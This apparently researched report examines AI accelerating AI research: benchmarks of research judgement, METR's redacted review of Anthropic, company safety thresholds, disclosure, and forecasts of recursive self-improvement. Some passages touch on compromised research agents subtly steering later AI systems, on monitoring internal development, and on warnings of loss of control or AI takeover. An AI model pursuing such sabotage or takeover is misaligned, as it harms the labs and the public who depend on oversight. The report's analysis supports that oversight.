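Both rates can be right, because most research runs improve quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose an expert scores 0.5 after 5 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that ends at 0.5 after 40 hours has done what the expert did in 5, so its compute multiplier is 0.125. A model that ends at 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that ends at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1. Going from 0.9 to 1.0 raises the final score by only 11% but doubles the compute multiplier. As models approach expert level, small gains in score therefore count as larger and larger savings in chip time.

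The published scores fit this explanation, though the figures for individual models are imprecise.

| From one model to a later one | Growth in compute multiplier | Growth in performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 4.0-fold | 2.4-fold |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.8 | 7.0-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 | 2.7-fold | 1.1-fold |

The 3-month figure is the relevant one for a company that wants the same findings from fewer chips, but the slower measure is probably the better guide for one that wants findings nobody has reached before. Both rates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 1.7 to 5 months for the compute multiplier and 8.4 to 29.8 months for the performance multiplier.

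TasteVal also gives some idea of what kind of judgement the models have. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the final AI submissions by originality. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published parts, and none contained a new invention. The same method found no inventions in the human submissions either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, or the tasks may not call for it.

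The experts were better at telling a real effect from noise. The strongest ones began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated a run, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Agents in the shadow evaluation made a similar mistake when they drew large conclusions from small tests.

### Why a score makes such a difference

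Opus 4.8, the model that failed both shadow evaluations, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best experts. TasteVal differs from the shadow evaluations in many ways, most obviously in that it gave the model a reliable score after every experiment.

An agent needs less judgement when its task has a score. It doesn't need to know which of 20 ideas is best if it can try them all and keep the winner, and it can tell that it has reached a dead end when the score stops rising. Companies can also use these scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, so models get more practice at scored tasks. An open-ended question has no such score, so the agent has to decide what would count as evidence, and nothing corrects it if it decides badly. This may be partly why people at OpenAI still have to step in on many of the longer tasks they give to agents.

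Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score more directly. On four of their tasks, they told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. The compute multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to about 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. If the effect is real, hiding the score roughly halves the benefit of a model's judgement. Both models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data chosen to resemble the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score badly.

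Even in this version somebody had chosen the problem and knew what success meant. A company deciding what to study next has neither advantage.

Trying everything also depends on each attempt taking little time and money. In the weak-to-strong study, each training run took less than two hours. A company can do 150 runs of that length, but not 150 frontier training runs that each take three months. Judgement matters most for experiments that are too expensive to repeat, and agents have had the least practice with those.

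### Whether judgement grows with everything else

Perhaps judgement is a skill like any other, and the failures of mid-2026 only show that models were not yet good enough at it. People said much the same about writing code a few years ago, and there is decent evidence that some parts of judgement improve with general ability.

On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has risen with models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index, doubling every 4.6 points since GPT-5.2. More reasoning also raises the multiplier, which for Claude Opus 5.0 was 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. Kirgis and colleagues likewise found that more reasoning produced better papers, though the papers still weren't good.

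Models are also getting better at predicting how experiments will turn out, which lets researchers skip those with obvious answers. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models had closed half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by about October 2030. This part of judgement is improving steadily, but much more slowly than the 3-month doubling might suggest.

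The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a test in which Claude and a human researcher each proposed the next step in a project. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the project had turned out, picked the better proposal. It preferred Opus 4.7's proposal half the time and Claude Mythos's 60% of the time. But the test seems to have started from points just before the researcher took a detour, so it may have compared Claude with people who were about to make a mistake. For that reason, and because a model was the judge, the test is weak evidence that AI generally chooses research directions as well as people do.

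It is unclear how closely a model's judgement follows its other abilities, such as coding. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compared 11 models on a coding benchmark and on a test of choosing between two ways to continue a long task. GPT-5.5 came eighth at coding but second at judgement, while DeepSeek V4 Flash came fifth at coding and tenth at judgement. The correlation was positive, but its 95% interval ran from 0.04 to 0.89, so the two skills could be almost unrelated or strongly related.

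Scale may also help less where nobody can supply a reliable training signal. Researchers often disagree about which proposals are worth pursuing, so Anthropic built a benchmark for judging proposals from cases where experienced people agree. That makes it easier to grade but leaves out disputed proposals, where good judgement might matter most. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues describe a worse problem in safety research, where people and agents may both miss some errors, even if the agents are trying to help, and then trust a wrong result. More capable agents could make such results more convincing without making them more accurate.

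AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing training signal, since a reviewer that can tell good research from bad could reward the good research. In the shadow evaluation, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft they asked it to judge. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. An easy test would be to give the same reviewer a mixture of strong and weak papers.

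The rival reading is therefore fairly convincing for designing experiments on a problem that someone else has chosen, but we have almost no way to measure a trend in AI's ability to choose the problem.

This gap also affects estimates of whether AI progress could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each index point currently adds 9% more research, below the 15% needed, but they left out gains from better experimental judgement. At the recent rate of improvement on TasteVal, those gains would make the same experiment compute go about 16% further with each point. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that this would make algorithmic progress self-sustaining under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, if results from one chip carry over to a frontier laboratory and AI directs all the experiments there. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress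 would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

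## What outsiders can see, and how companies decide that a threshold has been crossed

Anyone trying to judge whether AI progress could sustain itself needs to know how good the newest models are, how much computing power each useful finding takes, and how many of the ideas came from AI. AI companies have most of this information and publish little of it. They also write their own definitions of a dangerous speed-up and decide for themselves when they have reached one.

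### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, as thezvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing parts. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

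| METR's conclusion | What readers can see | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Scores on Anthropic's index, including those of three unreleased models | Much of the other evidence, and more detailed estimates |
| AI is the main cause | Summaries of interviews and informal staff polls | Most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate |
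| No major bottleneck is in sight for the next 12 months | The conclusion and METR's doubts about it | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

Readers can therefore judge the speed-up better than its cause. They still have to trust the scores for the speed-up, because outsiders can't run the tests on a model that Anthropic hasn't released. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, Infobae reports.

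That judgement deserves some weight. METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says the team was completely free to form its own conclusions. But other experts might have read the same data differently, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. One sceptic of intelligence explosions thought the published report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

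Outsiders can't see the redacted evidence, so they have to work backwards from the numbers they have. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted report, tried to estimate how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. The calculation starts from the doubling in the overall pace of progress. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be getting four to nine times as much done. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about tenfold, close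 to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

Other reasonable assumptions, such as ideas getting no harder to find, give an uplift of only about 3.5. METR saw internal data that could help narrow this range, but outsiders without that data can only argue about the assumptions.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

The three unreleased models were stronger than any the public had used. The Indian Express reports that METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, but understands that Anthropic uses other codenames internally. Without these models, METR's case for an acceleration would have been much weaker.

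CSET found that companies often use new models for research before releasing them. The same delay leaves outside testers further behind when progress is faster. Suppose a company releases every model four months after finishing it. If its models' scores rise by 14 points a year, its best internal model is about 5 points ahead of its best public one. If they rise by 27 points a year, the gap is 9 points.

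Even a public model may achieve more inside the company that developed it than outside. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, points out that AI companies can run their models with far more computing power than customers can. A test on an outsider's budget might therefore miss some of what a model contributes to its developer's research.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's evaluations of how well public models do work relevant to AI research that these models are also becoming harder to test. Outsiders' measurements of the models they can use are therefore becoming less precise, while the important models are becoming inaccessible to them.

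Using a model internally carries its own risks. Research agents can have as much access to a laboratory's code, data and models as a trusted employee. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised such an agent could subtly influence how the laboratory builds later AI systems. A safety assessment at a model's release would come too late to prevent this. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regularly assessing a whole company is a much more promising way to find risks from misaligned AI than assessing one model when it becomes public.

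### Reasons for secrecy

In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish gave two reasons for the redactions. He said the exact causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

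This is a good argument for keeping training methods secret, but a weaker one for hiding how much faster research has become or what fraction of the improvement came from AI, because those figures wouldn't show a rival how to achieve the same gains. Some figures do reveal something about methods, though. If Anthropic disclosed that most of its gains came from one stage of training, for example, rivals would know where to look. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic removed a given passage to slow down its rivals' research or to protect its own lead.

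The assessment came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest offering ever, according to KSL. A company whose progress has doubled may look more valuable to investors but more dangerous to regulators, so the offering gave Anthropic reasons both to advertise the speed-up and to play it down. During the assessment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. McCandlish said the project with METR had started earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating.

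METR also has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Donations fund it, but it relies on the companies for access to their models and for free use of them in its own research. METR's *Featured Research* marks most of its model evaluations as partnerships with the developer. The exceptions are all of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR could not have studied Anthropic's unreleased models without permission, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate on the next. For this reason, critics doubt that METR can act as a real check on Anthropic.

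There may also be some pressure in the other direction. Most nonprofits that work on AI safety, including METR, exist because their founders and donors worry about catastrophic risks, and alarming findings draw attention to those risks. METR's record suggests that either bias is modest, since it has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning while agreeing that the risk was low.

Anthropic has since promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. Mother Jones compares this unfavourably with the independence of bank examiners. Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential. The main difference is that a bank can't keep its examiners out, whereas an AI company still decides whether METR may enter and what it may publish.

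### How companies define a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tie safety measures to what each company's models can do. Both include thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the thresholds measure different things.

| Policy | Threshold | What would cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Lower level | A model that can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" |
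| Anthropic, 2025 | Higher level | AI that brings about two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" | Progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High | Help equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
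| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold concerns one model's ability, so a company could in principle test for it before relying on the model. But METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a laboratory's work can speed up a great deal before any model crosses this threshold. A model could also cross it with little effect on the laboratory's pace if a shortage of chips was holding everyone back.

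A threshold based on pace is closer to what people fear, but it gives a later warning, because a company may need most of a year to distinguish a faster trend from one good model. If its pace has doubled, by then it will have made nearly two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's 2026 wording reduces the delay by counting expected doublings as well as observed ones.

How high the threshold is also depends on the assumed rate of past progress. Anthropic's 2025 policy estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one year meant roughly thousandfold growth. Davidson and Houlden put the recent rate at only about tenfold a year. By their estimate, a company would have had to triple its recent pace, rather than double it, to cross the threshold.

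OpenAI's Critical level requires a much larger speedup than Anthropic's doubling. Suppose a new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024. A company that now needed 10 weeks would have doubled its pace and could cross Anthropic's threshold. To reach OpenAI's Critical level on speed alone, it would have to get down to 4 weeks and stay there for months. The two companies could therefore have the same evidence and describe their situations very differently.

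On November 17, 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement. The model had made a large jump on OpenAI's test of faster model training. Under the 2025 definition, the classification is a judgement about how much the model helps researchers. It does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving faster, and it can't show whether OpenAI has fallen behind Anthropic or overtaken it.

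Companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, divided models into safety levels and promised to define each level before the company's models reached the level below. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that by then the policy no longer included the detailed warning tests for level 4 that the company had originally promised. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the 2023 version in October 2024, and that its policy did set general capability thresholds for level 4. The company had recorded the change in a marked-up document on its website, but the main list of changes did not mention it.

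Some changes to threshold definitions are sensible. A threshold based on replacing an entry-level researcher made more sense when people expected AI to take over whole jobs one at a time. But if a company changes the definition of a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or is avoiding an inconvenient result. It would help if the company applied both the old and the new definition to its next few models.

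### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it considers its models safe enough. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Besides the problems with the staff survey Anthropic relied on, the summary of the results counted a missing answer as a "no".

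METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. Later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6, reassured it. Customers had also been using the model for months, and nobody had reported that it could automate research in an important field. Customer experience is a useful check on a public model, but it doesn't exist for a model that only its developer uses.

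Some of the evidence behind the February report was not public either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists what Anthropic shared privately, such as some results of its monitoring for signs of acceleration, the staff survey questions, and an internal review of the report. METR had also read a version of the report with five passages that the public one left out. Anthropic prepared changes in response to METR's first review.

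METR found from Anthropic's internal data that the next risk report, in August, understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published this on November 5, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing, and Anthropic had finished training two more models by then. A company progressing at twice its old pace changes as much in 16 weeks as it used to in 32, so a warning that outsiders can confirm only after this long gives them little advance notice.

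### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

In August, Anthropic did not believe its models were yet making two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to have specific protections in place by the time they are, including making its models harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. Declaring that it had crossed the threshold before those protections were ready would therefore be awkward for Anthropic.

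By early November, Anthropic had changed its position. It stated in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Companies word these filings carefully because false statements can lead to lawsuits. They also tend to list every risk they can think of, because investors have weaker grounds for complaint about risks they were warned of. The statement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic took the possibility seriously, but poor evidence of how close the threshold was.

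Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's findings seem to meet both conditions in the July 2026 policy, which are that the overall pace has doubled or is expected to double, and that AI is a plausible cause.

METR's estimated speed-up of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, and is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR's baseline for the past year was March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If that rate was faster than METR's baseline, the speed-up that counts under the policy is smaller than 1.9.

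The two sides may also disagree about how much of the doubling AI has to explain. METR's figures imply that AI alone has less than doubled the pace. But as Cotra describes the policy, overall progress has to double, and AI only has to be a plausible explanation. An expected doubling also counts. Cotra's reading therefore seems stronger than Anthropic's "imminently", unless Anthropic can show that it once sustained a faster pace without AI's help.

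McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking. To resolve the disagreement, the analysis would have to state which earlier period Anthropic uses for comparison and whether AI must account for the whole doubling. It would also have to cover Anthropic's unreleased models, since they changed METR's estimate.

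### What companies could disclose

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They claimed that the companies were close to fully automating that research. Some of them had presumably seen evidence that the public has not, but signing the letter did not disclose it. The think tank IFP assessed their argument and found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but it found that people understand much less about how far automation would speed up AI progress.

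Sarma and colleagues identify three kinds of data that neither AI laboratories nor the leading makers of AI hardware report systematically:

- how much of the research AI does;
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs;
- how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI generated.

Anthropic and Google publish versions of the first, but they count different things, so outsiders can't compare the companies. A shared definition and a fixed reporting schedule would help more than another high percentage.

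The second figure would show how far companies trust AI with a scarce resource. If agents directed 5% of a laboratory's experiments in one quarter and 40% in the next, its researchers must have come to value the agents' choices. But the figure would not show whether the experiments produced useful results.

The third comes closest to measuring the feedback loop. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than the last one, and the company attributes 12 of those points to better methods. If agents came up with methods worth 3 of those 12 points, AI's ideas produced 15% of the 20-point gain. If that share rose to 30% and then 50% over the next two models, the loop would be getting stronger. A company could estimate the value of each method by training small models with and without it. Deciding whether an idea came from a researcher or an agent is harder when the two have spent all week discussing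 the problem.

These totals would not reveal how the methods work, so McCandlish's worry about a roadmap applies to them only weakly. A company could publish the totals and show the details to reviewers who must keep them confidential. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed the more forceful step of a congressional subpoena to Anthropic, and thezvi thinks Congress should use one to obtain METR's full report.

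In October 2026 METR proposed broader questions that it thinks the public needs answered to assess the risk of losing control of advanced AI, including how fast capabilities are progressing. Companies could also publish the more specific figures that Ord and Cunningham and colleagues have asked for, such as how long each round of improvement takes and managers' estimates of how much extra staff or chips would help.

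The law requires little of this so far. METR's guide for laboratory staff covers four sets of rules for frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The requirement covers models before their release, which most outside testing does not. But a developer can comply with SB 53 without telling anyone how fast its models are improving or how much of the improvement comes from AI.

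## Forecasts of full automation and why they differ

Several well-known forecasts predict that AI will become able to take over AI research in 2027 or 2028. The median expert in one large survey predicts 2050, but for AI that outdoes skilled professionals at every kind of desk work. Part of the gap therefore comes from predicting different things. The rest comes from disagreement about how quickly the first kind of AI would lead to the second.

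The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and AI research by 2027. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, predicts when AI will become an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The August follow-up, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates slightly earlier. In November, after METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, the group moved its forecasts much earlier, according to Zvi's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*.

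Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave his odds for a fully autonomous system in *Import AI 455* (2026) and revised his view in October in *Import AI 476*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, repeated the company's target date in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*.

Two other sources collect forecasts about AI in general. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, and published their answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions.

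Interviews with AI researchers are less useful for estimating when full automation might happen. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on risks and how to reduce them. It cites two earlier interview studies that covered forecasts, but they had only eight and five participants.

| Who | Date stated | What exactly they predict | When |
|---|---|---|---|
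| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier than before |
| AI Futures Project | November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down much | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 10, 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
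| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement | Over 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
| Clark | October 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement becomes possible | More likely in 2027 than in 2028 |
| OpenAI, in Transformer | March 2026 | A "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" (a target) | March 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April to May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (median) |
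| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April to May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* | 2026 | Researchers' views on risks and safeguards | Dates are not its focus |

### Different targets

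An automated coder is the easiest of the AI Futures Project's three targets. A company could have one and still need people to choose experiments and interpret the results. The second target, a superhuman AI researcher, would do that work too. The third, which the group calls top-expert-dominating AI or TED-AI, would also have to replace lawyers, accountants and all other desk workers.

The definition alone can move a date by years. Metaculus's two questions have similar numbers of forecasters (about 1,800 and 1,900), but their answers are four years apart. Even frequent forecasters can lose track of which date goes with which target. In the LessWrong comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster claimed to have timelines between those of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. The forecaster then checked the numbers, found that their own dates were close to Lifland's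 for both the automated coder and TED-AI, and admitted that these views weren't very stable.

But definitions don't explain the largest gap in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's target is close to TED-AI, since both require AI to match or beat professionals at nearly all desk work. Yet the institute's median expert expects its target to be met more than twenty years after the date the AI Futures Project considers quite likely for TED-AI.

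Some of that gap may exist because the experts answered about six months before METR's report. Much of the rest probably depends on what forecasters expect to happen once AI can do AI research. Zvi explains that a superhuman researcher could build better AI, so TED-AI would follow quickly. Someone who thinks limited chips and slow experiments would hold that process back could expect a superhuman researcher in 2028 but TED-AI many years later.

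Slow adoption is another reason for long forecasts. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said that AI would need many more practical skills for a scenario like *AI 2027* to happen, and that enormous inertia in the real world would delay complete social change (quoted in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Guardian). This is a better argument for a late TED-AI than for a late superhuman researcher, because the researcher would work inside the company that built it.

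Clark's forecasts are about what AI could do, so they could come true even if a company kept people in charge. In May he gave about a 30% chance by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He gave no new percentage when he revised his forecast in October. A person can think 2027 is more likely than 2028 and still expect to wait until after 2027, for example if they give 2027 a 35% chance, 2028 a 30% chance and later years the remaining 35%.

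OpenAI's date is a goal, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may completely fail to reach it, HotNews.ro reports. OpenAI also decides what counts as success, so it could claim to have built the automated researcher on schedule under a looser definition, as it seems to have done with the automated research intern. Anthropic says it is on track to fully automate AI research "as soon as early 2027", according to *Monday AI Radar 23*. That is an earliest date, so it isn't comparable to a median forecast.

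Some of the most alarming recent dates are about losing control of AI. Zvi writes that, after METR's report, Lifland was "very worried" that this might happen within 3 to 12 months, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Both were describing a danger they took seriously, not giving the date they thought most likely.

### Conditions that change the date

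The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose two people both think there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, but one of them also sees a 30% chance of a pause long enough to rule out 2027. That person's overall forecast is $0.7 \times 0.6 = 42\%$, while the other's is still 60%. They disagree about whether it will probably happen in 2027, even though they agree about the technology.

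The AI Futures Project argues that if a superhuman researcher is coming in 2027, companies urgently need to pause or slow frontier development. A pause or slowdown would delay that date, so a later arrival would not by itself show that the group had misjudged the technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is also earlier than an unconditional forecast would be, because it assumes that such AI arrives this century. The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree by 2100 that such AI exists. Someone who held both views would give only about a 40% chance by 2050 ($0.8 \times 0.5$), so their unconditional median would be later than 2050.

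### Turning a trend into a date

A simple forecast needs a measured trend, a level that counts as automation, and an allowance for AI speeding up its own development. The trend can be METR's 50% time horizon, starting from 16 hours, which was METR's lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026.

Suppose AI could automate research once it could complete tasks that take a person a full work year of 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 125-fold, which takes

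$$\log_2 \frac{2000}{16} \approx 7 \text{ doublings}.$$

Recent estimates of the doubling time range from about three to four months. Seven doublings would take 21 months at the shorter doubling time, ending in December 2027, and 28 months at the longer one, ending in July 2028.

These dates depend heavily on the choice of a work year and a 50% success rate.

| Level that counts as automation | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 3 months each |
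|---|---|---|---|
| A work month (167 hours), 50% success | 3.4 | May 2027 | January 2027 |
| A work year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7 | July 2028 | December 2027 |
| A work year (2,000 hours), 80% success | 10.3 | August 2029 | October 2028 |

The last row assumes that the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5. The date varies more between rows than between columns, but nobody can measure the level that the rows represent. An AI that could finish any year-long programming task might still be bad at deciding which tasks were worth a year of work.

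The third step is to let the doubling time change. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, seven doublings take

$$4 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^6) \approx 21 \text{ months}.$$

If bottlenecks instead make each doubling take 10% longer than the last, the same seven doublings take 38 months, which moves the date from December 2027 to May 2029. The second doubling would take 4.4 months rather than 3.6, a difference METR could hardly detect with its current tasks.

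Forecasters can also easily count AI's help twice. The recent doubling times come from a period when AI was already speeding up some of the work, so halving a three-month doubling time because METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled may count the same acceleration again.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's original model also started from METR's time horizons, but used them to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. The model can therefore be used to estimate what would happen if the supply of chips grew more slowly or AI found better methods sooner, which can't be done by extrapolating from past horizons alone.

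A model of the later stages also has to include research judgement. One way is to assume that a company replaces each researcher as soon as AI has better judgement. Suppose ten researchers score from 1 to 10 for judgement, with an average of 5.5. If AI improves from 1 to 3, it replaces the two weakest researchers and the average rises to 5.8. If it improves from 7 to 9, the average rises from 7.6 to 9.1, which is five times the gain. A model built this way therefore shows a long period of little benefit before a rapid rise. Its forecast also depends on a score for judgement, which researchers have only begun to measure.

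Clark's method is less formal. He looks at trends across many benchmarks and treats creativity as the main thing AI still needs. He changed his forecast in October because of AI's recent results in mathematics and because models' experimental judgement, as measured by TasteVal, was doubling every three months. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) points out that TasteVal doesn't test how well models choose problems. TasteVal's measure of final results has also risen much more slowly, so it gives weaker support for bringing his date forward by a year.

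Naam disputes the trend itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can grade, and that data from OpenAI and Google show AI handles much shorter tasks in real work. If the only difference were a horizon four times shorter in real work, the forecast would need two more doublings, which would add eight months at four months each. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon, at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's chart would predict if extrapolated. Slower growth would delay the forecast much more. If the horizon doubled every eight months, the seven doublings would take until November 2030.

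Naam's data cover only a few months and include little from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same kind of detail, so they don't contradict METR's finding there. They are still a good reason to distrust any forecast that treats a 16-hour benchmark task as two days of a researcher's job.

### How forecasters have done so far

*AI 2027* is hard to grade as a forecast because it is also a story. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, although more detail makes a scenario less likely to come true. The story's overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

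By early 2026 Kokotajlo had written that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and the team had moved its estimate for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and its date for superintelligence to 2034, according to HotNews.ro. Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder was slightly earlier, late 2029. Murray said many other people had lengthened their forecasts over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was.

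Later forecasts erred in the other direction, putting automation too late. In the April update, three months after the group had published its model, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder became about a year and a half earlier. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was around 2030 before METR's November report and 2027 after it. Lifland calculates that, if METR is right, AI's speedup of its own development is now five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Naam's data suggest that AI is still behind the scenario on real research tasks. Both could be true, because Lifland compares the scenario with the pace at Anthropic, while Naam compares it with the length of tasks at OpenAI.

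Zvi reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that followed. Events with a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, so one of them is only modest evidence of a bad forecast. Likewise, in early 2026 Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, it won't make the 10% estimate a mistake.

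Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. The fairest comparison is with the part of METR's estimate that is due to AI, which is about 1.7. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but METR's estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen by a factor of only 1.3. If AI had caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range.

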